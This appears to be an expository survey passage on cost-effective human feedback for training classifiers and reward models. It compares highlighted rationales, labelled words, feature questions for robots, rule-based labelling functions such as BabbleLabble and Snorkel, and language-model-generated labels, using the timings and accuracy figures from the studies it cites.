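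He and colleagues used the recordings to predict how each annotator would judge new pairs. They showed a language model a few of the person's past judgements and asked it to choose the first reply, the second reply or neutral. Adding the spoken reasons raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% for harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% for helpfulness. Using four examples instead of one raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points for harmlessness and 2.8 for helpfulness, averaged over every kind of example, but using eight instead of four added almost nothing.

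When the model has only one or two examples of a person's judgements, collecting a few more is probably a better use of the time than asking for an explanation. Once it has four, explanations may help more, at least for a model that learns only from its prompt. The gains are modest in either case. Averaged over all the set-ups He and colleagues tried, the predictions were not significantly better than always guessing the person's most common answer.

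The interface in the same study also recorded the annotators' clicks, scrolling and pauses as they worked, which took them no extra time. Adding these records to the prompt made the predictions worse.

### Do annotators give the same reasons?

People agree far more on whether a film review is positive than on which words make it so. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, gave the same ten reviews to 332 people and varied the instructions and the interface. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of annotators. Alpha for the labels was between 0.8 and 1.0 on every review, but alpha for the highlighted words was only about 0.3.

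Some of this inconsistency comes from differences in how much people highlight. Among participants given instructions modelled on those of Zaidan and colleagues, a quarter marked less than 9% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18%. The typical participant highlighted 14% of the words when the interface let them drag across a phrase, but only 6% when they had to click each word separately. People tended to mark a whole phrase such as "worst movie I have seen" when they could drag, and just "worst movie" when they couldn't.

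Zaidan and colleagues reported what looks like much better agreement. Between 40% and 80% of one annotator's highlights overlapped with another's, depending on the pair, and 76% to 91% overlapped with those of at least one of the other three annotators. But they counted any overlap as a match, so "worst movie" and "worst movie I have seen" would agree completely, while alpha counts the extra words as disagreements. The two results are compatible if people often notice the same passages but disagree about where they start and end.

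Differences at the edges of highlights are mostly noise that a learner can allow for. Zaidan and Eisner fitted their model of highlighting habits to each annotator separately. Highlights added 4.5 points on average over labels alone when the program used the annotator's own habits, and 2 points when it used another annotator's.

Other disagreements concern the meaning of a passage. One film annotator highlighted "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to see the film, while another marked part of the same passage as evidence for a negative verdict. Such disagreements can help identify unreliable judgements. When McDonnell and colleagues discarded judgements whose excerpts overlapped little with anyone else's, the accuracy of five workers' combined judgements rose from 92% to 96%.

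Sullivan and colleagues also found that labels with highlights took about 2.5 times as long as labels alone. Their participants chose the label on one screen and highlighted the words on the next, so they couldn't mark a phrase when they first came to it. That may be why the ratio is somewhat higher than it was for most annotators in the 2007 study.

### Human highlights and pretrained models

The 2007 classifier had to learn from the reviews that "superb" is praise, and highlighting the word provided much of that information. A pretrained language model has already learned this in pretraining, so the same highlight should teach it much less.

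Researchers have collected many datasets for testing this. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 40 text collections with human reasons attached, on subjects from beer reviews to court cases. Other well-known collections include e-SNLI, which adds explanations to pairs of sentences, and ERASER, which combines several rationale datasets into one benchmark.

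According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, Sharma and Bilgic suggested in 2018 that one document with rationales could be worth as many as 20 without, and Hancock and colleagues, who turned written reasons into labelling functions, claimed that one explanation could be worth 100 labels. Neither figure accounts for how long the responses took. Sullivan and colleagues were more cautious, citing many studies in which training on existing rationales brought marginal gains or reduced accuracy.

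*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared human highlights with extra labels. The researchers took a model already trained on medical text and taught it to identify from pathology reports which of 69 sites in the body a cancer had started in. Adding 96,679 highlighted passages to the initial 87,252 labelled reports raised accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, which is within the margin of error. Adding the same number of new labelled reports instead raised it to 90.3%.

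Metzner and colleagues conclude that annotators who want accuracy should label more reports. But their comparison counts each highlight as the same amount of work as a whole new report, and the reports averaged almost 600 words, which takes 80 to 130 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. A specialist who marks a passage while reading might need only a few seconds more. The highlights produced a sixth of the gain from new reports, so as a rough guide, they would improve accuracy more per minute if each took less than a sixth as long as a new report.

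The break-even point also depends on the model. Metzner and colleagues tested a second version with a component designed to pick out phrases. For this model, the highlights raised accuracy half as much as the new reports did, and raised a score that counts rare and common cancers equally about 70% as much. Both models received each highlight as a separate short document with its own label. Using highlights to direct the model's attention inside the full report had performed worse in preliminary tests, so a way of using rationales that worked for a simple word counter won't necessarily work for other models.

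### Reasons written by a model

Many recent studies of rationales use no human reasons. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) had a commercial language model, Hunyuan-turbo, write 252,507 explanations for Chinese tasks such as identifying a text's topic or stance. The model was given the correct label before explaining it, and people checked and revised the explanations. Shi and colleagues then trained smaller models in several ways. The table gives their average accuracy on five tasks, with model size in billions of parameters.

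| Training method | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Label followed by explanation | 68.1% | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| Labels and explanations as separate, mixed examples | 70.5% | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| Labels and explanations scored separately | 77.0% | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Most ways of adding explanations made the models worse. Training usually averages the error over every word or word fragment the model must produce, and an explanation has far more of these than a label, so training mostly teaches the model to write explanations. The method in the last row averages the label and explanation errors separately, then adds the two averages, so the explanation's length doesn't reduce the label's influence.

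Zaidan and Eisner had run into the same problem in 2008. Their 100 reviews contained 100 labels but about 74,000 words, each either inside or outside a highlight. When labels and highlights both counted in full, the program predicted the highlights better but classified reviews noticeably worse. They solved this by reducing the weight of the highlights to between 1/50 and 1/300. A program trained with equal weight on every bit of a rationale will learn mainly the annotator's habits.

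Even with the best method, the benefit shrank as the models grew, from 3.6 points for the smallest to 0.4 for the largest. It was bigger on tasks that the models had not trained on, but it also shrank with model size. In reading comprehension, explanations raised the smallest model's accuracy from 28.2% to 39.4%, but the 7-billion-parameter model's only from 80.8% to 81.4%. Today's leading models have learned far more than any of these, so explanations of such simple tasks would probably help them less.

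These results can't show how much a person's reasons help a learner, because the two kinds of rationale carry different information. A phrase highlighted by a person shows something about how that person reached the decision, while a model's explanation of a label it was given adds only information the model already contained. Such an explanation can help a smaller model that lacks this information, and it takes little human time, but it reveals nothing new about the annotator.

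Models can now supply highlights as well. *LIME-LLM* (2026) used a language model to highlight two collections of sentences that had no highlights. The researchers first compared several models' highlights with human ones on a set of hateful and ordinary posts. They chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the most reliable and gave it 30 hand-marked examples for each collection. It then highlighted thousands of sentences, and the researchers kept only those it had also labelled correctly. This keeps out reasons for wrong answers, but it also leaves no highlights on the sentences the model mislabelled, where a person's reasons would be hardest to replace.

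## Labelled words in place of labelled documents

A highlight applies only to the document it appears in, and the annotator has to read that document first. An annotator can judge a word on its own without reading a document, since "puck" suggests hockey in almost any message about sport. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) timed both kinds of judgement. A feature is any property of an example that a learner can use, and the features here were words and short phrases.

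Eight people each worked on a few of five sorting tasks, such as separating baseball messages from hockey messages or picking out news about Hurricane Mitch. They took 2.82 seconds on average to judge whether a word was relevant and 14.31 seconds to label a document. If each answer gives at most one bit, a person can provide up to 21 bits a minute by judging words and 4 by labelling documents. Kappa for the words averaged 0.68 and ranged from about 0.5 for the company earnings task to 0.86 for the hurricane task.

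Raghavan and colleagues tested whether people chose useful words by building an "oracle", a program that used the labels of every document to rank words by how much they reveal about the class. They mixed its top 20 words with lower-ranked ones. Participants picked out 65% of the top 20, and 58% of the words they marked were among those 20. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents, about 12 minutes' work, found only 38% of the top 20.

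People can recognise a useful word without fully understanding the subject. A participant with no background in finance often confused reports on earnings with reports on acquisitions, but still found 14 of the 20 best words for earnings. Jargon is harder to recognise. One person rejected "ct" and only realised that it stood for "cents" when reading the documents.

### Rescaling the chosen words

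The classifier was a support vector machine, as in the film review study. Raghavan and colleagues multiplied the count of every word marked relevant by ten and left the other counts unchanged. Training finds the smallest weights that separate the classes. A word with large counts can separate them with a small weight, so it has more influence on the trained classifier.

Suppose a document in one class contains word A once and word B twice, and a document in the other class contains A twice and B once. Without advice from an annotator, the two words get weights of equal size. If the annotator marks A as relevant, each occurrence of A counts as ten and its weight becomes ten times as large as B's, so an occurrence of A moves the score 100 times as far as an occurrence of B. Unmarked words keep some influence, which limits the damage when an annotator overlooks a relevant one.

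Raghavan and colleagues then used the judgements they had already collected to simulate a program that shows the labeller up to ten words after each document it selects for labelling. The table gives F1, which combines the share of a topic's documents that the program finds with the share of the documents it assigns to the topic that belong there. The times are calculated from the average times above.

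| Task | 7 documents | 7 documents and up to 50 words | 22 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Annotation time | 1.7 minutes | 4.0 minutes | 5.2 minutes |

On four of the tasks, the labelled words helped about as much as spending the extra time on documents might have. The exception was Hurricane Mitch, which was one topic in a collection of 67,111 documents. Labelling a few documents taught the program little about it, while the name "Mitch" is almost enough to identify a document on the topic. "Storm" is much less useful, because it appears in half the documents on Hurricane Mitch and three quarters of those on Hurricane George.

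### From a labelled word to a training target

Raghavan and colleagues asked only whether a word was relevant, so the program still needed labelled documents to learn which class the word indicated. Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, asked for the class as well and trained classifiers without any labelled documents. A generalized expectation criterion is a term in the training objective that rewards a model when its average predictions match what someone expects. It works as follows:

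1. The annotator labels "puck" as a hockey word.
2. The program turns this into a target distribution: of the documents containing "puck", 90% should be about hockey and 10% about baseball. The 90% is a fixed setting, so the annotator doesn't have to estimate it.
3. The model predicts a class for every unlabelled document containing "puck", and the program averages the predicted probabilities.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring the average closer to the target.

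The measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ target(y) × ln[target(y) / average(y)]

where the sum is over the classes y. Suppose the model gives hockey an average probability of 60%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23. It falls to 0.04 when the average reaches 80% and to zero at 90%, then rises to 0.14 at 99%. Training therefore also discourages the model from relying too heavily on the word.

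With many labelled words, training maximises

O = −Σₖ Dₖ − Σⱼ θⱼ² / 2σ²

The first sum is over the labelled words and the second is over all the model's weights, θ. Druck and colleagues set σ to 1. The second term penalises large weights, which helps the model learn about words that nobody labelled. Suppose "goal" often appears alongside "puck". In a document containing each word once, a weight of 2 on "puck" has the same effect as a weight of 1 on each word, but the penalty is 2 rather than 1. Training therefore tends to give "goal" some weight too.

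The target applies to the average, so the model can still classify a particular message that mentions a puck as baseball. In *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, Mann and McCallum (2010) contrast this with an earlier method that applied the target to each document separately. The difference matters when people state how common each class is. If 70% of documents belong to one class, a model that gave every document a 70% chance of belonging to it would match the figure but assign every document to that class.

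### Thirty seconds against twelve minutes

Druck and colleagues timed three people, who each labelled 100 words and then 100 documents on three tasks, which were telling IBM from Mac computers, medicine from space, and baseball from hockey. They could skip anything unclear. On average, labelling words was 3.7 times faster than labelling documents, and the resulting classifiers' final accuracy was 1.0% higher.

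In the most striking result, from one person on the IBM and Mac task, 30 seconds of labelling words produced a more accurate classifier than 12 minutes of labelling documents. The method used for documents may explain part of this gap. It also learned from unlabelled text, and its accuracy jumped erratically from one half-minute to the next.

Only 62% of the word labels matched those of a simulated expert with access to all the true labels, whereas 95% of the document labels were correct. But Druck and colleagues had made the simulated expert deliberately conservative, and they found that many of the words labelled only by the annotators were moderately relevant. The annotators also labelled 96% of the words that the expert accepted. Weak words probably do harm mainly because they get the same 90% target as "puck". Druck and colleagues suggest letting annotators say how strongly a word indicates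 a class.

One annotator did noticeably worse than the others, matching the expert on between 41% and 52% of word labels. Druck and colleagues suspect this person didn't know the subjects well enough, and recommend letting annotators look through the data first. That would add to the setup time, though only once.

Labelling words can be efficient because a single judgement constrains the model's predictions on every document containing the word, but a mistaken judgement affects all of those documents too. The method works poorly when no single word determines the class. "Funny" usually indicates a good review, but not in "not funny" or "trying hard to be funny", and such cases need more complex rules than single-word labels.

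Even when good words exist, the annotator has to think of them or see them on a list. Druck and colleagues made their lists by automatically grouping words that tend to appear together. On film reviews, a simulated annotator accepted only about 5 of 50 candidate words, and 20 labelled reviews were enough to match the resulting classifier. When an oracle chose the candidates instead, the annotator accepted 44, and matching the classifier took 150 labelled reviews. The automatic grouping probably sorted words by subject, such as war or romance, rather than by whether they express approval.

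### Asking about the right words

A program can look for better words to have labelled as it learns. *Active Learning by Labeling Features* (Druck, Settles and McCallum, 2009) scored each word by multiplying the model's average uncertainty where the word appears by the logarithm of the word's frequency. The logarithm keeps very rare words off the list of candidates without letting very common ones dominate it.

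They tested this on dividing apartment advertisements and bibliographic references into fields, such as rent or author. Labelling a word took 4 seconds and skipping one took 2, while labelling text directly took 0.7 seconds per word or symbol. After ten simulated minutes, labelling words chosen by the program gave 74.6% accuracy on the advertisements and 88.1% on the references. The best results from labelling whole examples were 57.9% and 83.2%. Labelling the most frequent words instead gave 71.6% and 79.8%, so the choice of words mattered more for the references. Three real annotators also did better with words than with whole examples, but the program took four to six minutes to retrain after every two minutes of labelling words.

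*Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) describes a much faster tool called DUALIST. It shows documents on one side of the screen and candidate words on the other, with a column for each class. Annotators can also type in their own words. The classifier estimates how often each word occurs in each class, and labelling a word with a class adds 50 imaginary occurrences of it to that class. The program then makes provisional predictions for the unlabelled documents and counts their words at a tenth of the usual weight. This usually takes less than a second.

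Settles asked five colleagues to spend six minutes on each of three document collections. They took 3.2 seconds to label a suggested word, 5.9 to add their own and 10.8 to label a document. In 13 of the 15 trials, using both words and documents gave better results than using documents alone. In one of the other two, the person gave only four words for film reviews, all of which they typed in themselves. In the other, the person gave 71% of their word labels to a single type of university web page, which biased the classifier towards it.

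The annotators mostly labelled words for the first three minutes and documents for the last three, perhaps because they had run out of obvious words. In a simulation with news articles, forcing an oracle to label 100 words per class instead of 10 reduced accuracy, because some of the extra words were weak indicators of their class, such as "south" for company acquisitions. It therefore seems best to label words first and switch to documents once good words become scarce.

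The training method also matters. Settles found that with ten oracle-chosen words per class, generalized expectation criteria gave 50% accuracy on baseball and hockey, no better than guessing, while DUALIST's method gave 97%. With more than 30 words per class, generalized expectation was often better. The 2008 study got a much better result from generalized expectation with few words, an F1 of 0.92 on the same pair of topics with about 11 words in total. The two studies probably differ because of the settings or the choice of words.

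Labelled words, like highlights, should help a pretrained language model much less than they helped these classifiers. But the problem in reward learning is to find out which features matter to a particular person, and a model doesn't learn that from pretraining.

### Asking which feature decided a comparison

A robot's reward function is often a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars. A comparison between two drives shows which one the person prefers, but not why. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, therefore added a second question: which feature was most responsible for the preference? They modelled the answer as

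P(feature f) ∝ exp(β × weight of f × difference in f)

where β again measures how reliable the person is. Suppose β is 1 and there are seven features. The weight times the difference is 2 for distance from other cars, 1 for speed and 0 for the rest. The person names distance 49% of the time, speed 18%, and each of the others 7%. The program can use the answer to estimate the weights.

With seven features, the extra question can add up to 2.8 bits to the one bit from the comparison, and the person can answer it without watching any more driving. Ten people answered 20 queries with the extra question and 20 without, then judged the resulting driving. They preferred the driving learned with the extra question 74% of the time. Basu and colleagues didn't report how long the answers took, so it is unclear how much of this advantage would remain if both kinds of query were given the same total time.

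In a pilot, people's comparisons also became more consistent when they were asked the extra question. By then the program was choosing pairs that differed in only a few features, which may have made them easier to compare. Simulations suggested that people should be allowed to answer "I don't know", just as the annotators above could skip an unclear word.

### Learning from what people leave out

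Someone who says they chose a mushroom for its colour and smell implies that its weight didn't matter. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, used such omissions to create more training data. If the person prefers mushroom A, the program swaps the weights of the two mushrooms and assumes that the person would still prefer A. When a person mentions two of six features, the program can swap the other four in 15 combinations, turning one answer into as many as 16 training pairs. The gains were largest when only a few features affected the reward, and if all six matter, the program has nothing to swap.

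Peng and colleagues tested three formats on 36 people, 12 in each group. The group that compared mushrooms feature by feature took significantly longer than the group that only chose a mushroom. Oddly, the third group did not take significantly longer than the group that only chose, even though it made the same comparisons and also described the important features. Differences between people in such small groups may have hidden the extra time. Participants also worked from scoring rules they were given, which is easier than explaining their own preferences.

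Stated reasons can also prevent a robot from learning from coincidences, much as counterexamples do. If the preferred drives all happen to be on sunny days, a reward model may learn to reward sunshine. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models to rely on what a written reason mentions, such as avoiding collisions. When conditions changed, these models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives.

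### Robots that name the feature

The robot can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot that carries a coffee mug and has learned from demonstrations that neglected one feature, such as distance from a person. The robot discards what it inferred about that feature but keeps the rest. It then shows the person pairs of movements that differ mainly in that feature and tells them what to look for.

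In a study with 12 people, discarding the faulty inference and naming the feature each improved what the robot learned from ten comparisons. Doing both helped more than the sum of their separate effects, and naming the feature also made the task feel like less work. However, the robot always had a correct diagnosis of what it had missed.

When a person concentrates on one feature, their answers no longer show how important it is relative to the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few comparisons and then declined. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but haven't tested when to do so.

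An alternative is to name the feature and ask for another demonstration, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). Merker and colleagues compared workload ratings from the two studies, but not the time taken. Participants rated comparisons as much less physically demanding than moving the robot's arm by hand, but the difference in overall workload could have been due to chance.

All these methods need a list of features that people can understand, and the list may lack the important one. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to revise the list and demonstrations to learn how much each feature matters. People can also teach a new feature by moving the robot from where the feature is strong to where it is absent. But such a movement usually changes several things at once, so the robot may learn the wrong feature.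 *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposes moving an object in the scene instead. The robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the correction.

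## Written rules that label data automatically

Unlike a labelled word, which can only link "wife" to marriage, a written rule can also require the word to come just before someone's name. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) described BabbleLabble, a system that turns an annotator's reason for a label into a labelling function and runs it on thousands of unlabelled examples.

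They tested it on three tasks. In Spouse, the annotator reads a sentence from a news article and decides whether it suggests that two named people are married. In Disease, the question is whether a chemical causes a disease, and in Protein, it is whether a kinase (a type of enzyme) acts on a protein.

### From a sentence to a training set

Suppose the sentence is "Paul Reed and his wife Ana Costa opened the bakery in 2009". The annotator labels the two as married and adds, "because 'his wife' is right before person 2". The explanation then goes through four steps:

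1. A parser with 200 templates translates the explanation into every program it might mean. The word "right" is ambiguous, so one program checks whether "his wife" comes immediately before the second name, and another checks whether it comes somewhere to the right of that name.
2. A set of filters removes bad translations. "His wife" is to the left of "Ana Costa", so the second program gives the wrong answer on the annotator's own example and the filters discard it. They also discard programs that label every example the same way or duplicate another program. If several programs from one explanation survive, only the one that applies to the fewest examples stays.
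3. The surviving program becomes a labelling function. It votes "married" when "his wife" comes immediately before the second name and abstains otherwise. BabbleLabble runs it on 22,195 unlabelled pairs of names, along with the functions from other explanations, and combines their votes into a probability for each pair.
4. An ordinary classifier trains on these probabilities.

The third step gives more weight to accurate functions. Suppose the "his wife" function, which is right 90% of the time, votes for marriage on another sentence, and a function that is right 60% of the time votes against it. A simple majority vote would be a tie. But if both answers were equally likely beforehand and the two functions err independently, the odds in favour of marriage are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6), or 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

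Nobody tells the program how accurate each function is. It estimates this from how often the functions agree. If two functions are right with probabilities a and b and err independently, then

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three functions give three such equations, enough to find all three accuracies. If the pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, and all three functions are better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. BabbleLabble estimates the accuracies of all its functions at once by finding the values that make the observed votes most probable.

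This can fail badly when functions share their errors. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), which describes the software that BabbleLabble uses for this step, gives an extreme example. Five functions are identical and no better than a coin flip, while five others are independent and 99% accurate. Because the identical functions always agree, a program that assumes independence rates them as 100% accurate and the other five as 50% accurate. The software reduces this risk by searching for correlated functions first.

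The final classifier can label examples on which every function abstains. On the Disease task, it learned to rely on the phrase "could produce a" between the chemical and the disease, although none of those words appeared in the explanations. Adding the classifier raised the average F1 from 42.3 to 46.6 out of 100.

Translation errors mattered little. Between 10% and 23% of the parser's programs were correct translations, depending on the task, but the filters raised this to between 84% and 89%. When Hancock and colleagues replaced the parser's output with perfect translations, the average F1 rose by only 0.2. People's own rules often had more room for improvement. A function that looked for "husband" immediately before the first name was right 14% of the time, and changing it to the second name raised this to 66%.

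### Thirty explanations or sixty labels

On average, collecting 30 explanations took as long as collecting 60 labels. The table compares the F1 scores for equal collection time and gives the number of labels needed to match the explanations' score.

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | Labels needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Disease | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
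| Protein | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150 to 300 |

Hancock and colleagues report that explanations made training 5 to 100 times faster than labels did, measured by the number of responses. An explanation takes twice as long to give as a label, so the speedup in time is half as large. It was at least 50-fold on Spouse, but only 2.5- to 5-fold on Protein.

Married couples make up only 8% of the test pairs in the Spouse data, which helps explain the difference. A random sample of 60 labels would include only about five couples. Calling every pair married would score 14.8, so the classifier trained on 60 labels had learned almost nothing. An annotator who writes "his wife" gives the classifier a clue that it would otherwise need many more labelled couples to find. Spouse also had more than three times as much unlabelled text as either of the other tasks, and a rule is more useful when it labels more text.

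The Disease result is less impressive than it looks, because answering "yes" every time would score 37.4 on that task, which is higher than the model trained on 60 labels and only five points below the one trained on explanations. The person who wrote the explanations also didn't have to come up with the rules, because they were translating existing Python ones into English.

Hancock and colleagues also had to set up the parser, which included collecting 500 explanations for the Spouse task to find out which phrases it should support. The same parser then worked for all three tasks, so a larger project could spread the setup work over many tasks.

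### A day of writing rules

Snorkel users normally write their own labelling functions in Python. Ratner and colleagues tested whether this is a good use of time by inviting 15 researchers to a workshop and giving them the Spouse task. The workshop, described in the longer journal version of *Snorkel*, lasted seven hours, including lessons and 2.5 hours for writing functions. One participant declined to write any, and the other 14 wrote a median of ten, typically two lines long.

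Their classifiers had an average F1 of 30.4. For comparison, the researchers trained classifiers on 2,500 labels from Mechanical Turk, which represent seven hours of work at ten seconds per label. These classifiers averaged 20.9, or 22.5 when the researchers drew more samples from the same labels.

Ratner and colleagues describe the participants as 2.8 times faster, which is seven hours of hand labeling divided by 2.5 hours of writing rules and leaves out the time spent teaching them to use Snorkel. With the teaching included, both methods took seven hours, and rules scored eight to ten points higher on F1. Someone who had already learned Snorkel would save time on the next project.

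Individual scores varied widely, from 12.0 to 48.7, and six of the 14 participants did worse than the hand labels. The lowest scorers tended to write functions that identified too few unmarried pairs, probably because it is harder to think of evidence that two people are not married. People with strong Python skills got the best results, while experience with text mining made no difference.

A better classifier might have reversed the result. On the same Spouse data, Hancock and colleagues' classifier scored 22.8 with 1,000 labels and 41.8 with 3,000. With 2,500 labels, it would probably have beaten the average Snorkel participant, unless using the same classifier had also raised the participants' scores.

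People can also create rules without programming. *Data Programming by Demonstration* (Evensen and Choi, 2020) presents Ruler, a tool that proposes rules based on phrases the user highlights. Ten data scientists spent 15 minutes being taught Ruler and 30 minutes working with it, and did the same with Snorkel. The resulting classifiers were about equally good. Participants found Ruler easier to use but said that Snorkel let them express more.

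### Training on the labels that rule systems already use

Systems that learn from rules usually also need some human labels to choose training settings and decide when to stop training. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested whether it would be better to train on those labels directly, using eight datasets and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model.

Without any human labels, the rule-based methods were barely more accurate than the votes of the rules alone. With about ten human labels per class, fine-tuning RoBERTa on those labels usually beat the rule-based methods, which used the labels only for checking. On one harder task, finding 18 types of names and other items in text, fine-tuning needed 400 labelled sentences to do so.

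Labeling ten examples for each of six classes would take ten minutes at ten seconds per label, while the Snorkel participants spent about 15 minutes on each rule. A minute of labeling may also cost less, because the annotator doesn't need to know how to program.

A team can also train a model on the output of its rules first and then on its human labels. Zhu and colleagues found that this helped when labels were very scarce, but with 50 labels per class it improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. The most useful labels were often those that contradicted the rules. When more than 70% of the human labels agreed with the rules, the benefit fell substantially, since those labels could reinforce the rules' mistakes.

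BabbleLabble is open to the same objection, because Hancock and colleagues used human labels to choose its settings. They had 1,011 labels for Protein, and in their results training on 1,000 labels scored 57.6, ten points more than the explanations. The 773 labels for Disease would have done about as well as the explanations, and the 2,796 for Spouse would have scored around 40, ten points less than the explanations. But these comparisons use a simple classifier that had to learn the tasks from scratch, and a pretrained model would probably need fewer labels.

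### Crossover points on harder tasks

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, argue that Zhu and colleagues' datasets were too easy. Many had only a few classes, with similar numbers of examples in each. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of harder tasks, BoxWRENCH, and measured crossover points on it. They also trained the rule-based classifier further on the same human labels, so the crossover is the point at which the rules stop helping.

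They confirmed that the crossover came before 200 labels on four of six older datasets. It came after 1,000 on two of the new tasks, Amazon31 (sorting product reviews into 31 categories) and Banking77 (sorting bank customers' questions into 77). On a third, Claude9 (finding unfair clauses in online terms of service), the labels had still not caught up after all 200 had been used.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Spread over 77 classes, 1,000 labels is only 13 per class, close to the ten that were usually enough for Zhu and colleagues. Someone still has to label all 1,000 examples, so rules could save more time when there are many classes, although more classes also need more rules.

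BoxWRENCH counts labels but does not time the people who wrote the rules. If labelling takes ten seconds per example, 1,000 labels take 2.8 hours, and writing Banking77's 209 rules would take equally long at 48 seconds each. The rule writers also had about 250 labelled examples, which reduces the break-even time to 36 seconds per rule. At the Snorkel participants' pace, 209 rules would take 52 hours. Lists of banking keywords should be much quicker to write than a beginner's Python functions, but without timings it is unclear whether the rules saved any time.

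A crossover point also doesn't show how much the rules help before it. On ChemProt, a task about chemicals and proteins, Zhang and colleagues improved an existing set of rules with help from a neuroscience PhD student, which moved the crossover for F1 from about 800 labels to about 1,600. But the new rules with 200 labels were about as accurate as 401 labels alone, so the rules were worth about 200 labels. With 803 labels, they added only half a percentage point of accuracy.

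On Claude9, a law graduate student's rules combined with 50 labels matched 200 labels alone. More than 90% of the clauses belong to one class, so even 200 labels include few examples of each kind of unfair clause. Rare classes also gave rules an advantage on Spouse and labelled words an advantage on the Hurricane Mitch task. In all three cases, the rare classes had distinctive wording, so a person could describe examples that random labelling would seldom include.

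The improved ChemProt rules applied to 81% of examples, down from 86%, but their combined votes were right 63% of the time, up from 55%. This fits a broader finding by Hsu, Karamanolakis and Gravano (2024), in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, that a rule's precision matters more than the number of examples it covers. They also compared writing rules with labelling well-chosen examples and found that both were important across six datasets.

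Rules can also be reused when a task changes. Zhang and colleagues applied rules written for English voice-assistant requests to Chinese and Japanese ones, without writing new rules, by machine-translating the requests into English. In both languages, it took more than 1,000 hand labels to match the rules' performance.

### Language models that write the rules or the labels

Language models can now write labelling functions from a description of the task. In *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (2023), Guan, Chen and Koudas tested DataSculpt, an early system of this kind, on 12 datasets. A later system, Alchemist, has a model write a few labelling programs instead of labelling every example itself. According to *The ALCHEmist* (2024), this cost about 500 times less and gave better results on five of eight datasets.

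Zhu and colleagues' objection applies here too. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared DataSculpt and Alchemist with a small neural network trained only on human labels, with 18 to 1,800 labels depending on the dataset. The network beat DataSculpt on 10 of the 11 datasets and Alchemist on 7.

Lam and colleagues' own system, EXPONA, outperformed the network on ten of eleven datasets and matched it on the other, with a median gain of about two percentage points. However, only one of its three types of labelling function consists of rules written by a language model, while the other two are small classifiers trained on the same human labels. On one dataset, label quality peaked at 20 functions of each type and fell with 40, because the extra functions were noisy or redundant.

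Rules written by a model can be as shallow as those written by a person. One Yelp reviewer complained that a shop was closed to the public despite the opening hours on its storefront. Alchemist's labeling function looked for phrases such as "great service" and "rude staff", found none in the review and left it unlabeled.

A language model can read the review and follow an instruction in ordinary language, so it doesn't need keywords. According to *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT's labels matched or beat those of crowd workers on several classification tasks. Pangakis and Wolken showed that labels from a language model can also train other classifiers effectively.

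*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared classifiers trained to detect hate speech on TikTok using either a GPT model's labels or human labels. 3,800 model labels were about as useful as 3,800 human labels. A larger set of 24,774 model labels cost a tenth as much as the human ones and gave better results for three of the four classifiers tested. For tasks like this, a model can supply ordinary labels that are about as useful as a person's and far cheaper.

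However, the models' mistakes are harder to average out. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026), which describes a labelling system in commercial use, reports that a second or third model often gives the same label as the first, so a vote among models adds little. The system accepts a model's label when the model is confident and otherwise asks a person. If that person disagrees with the model, a second person decides. People therefore spend their time on the doubtful cases, but nobody checks the model's confident mistakes.

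## Counterexamples made by editing existing examples

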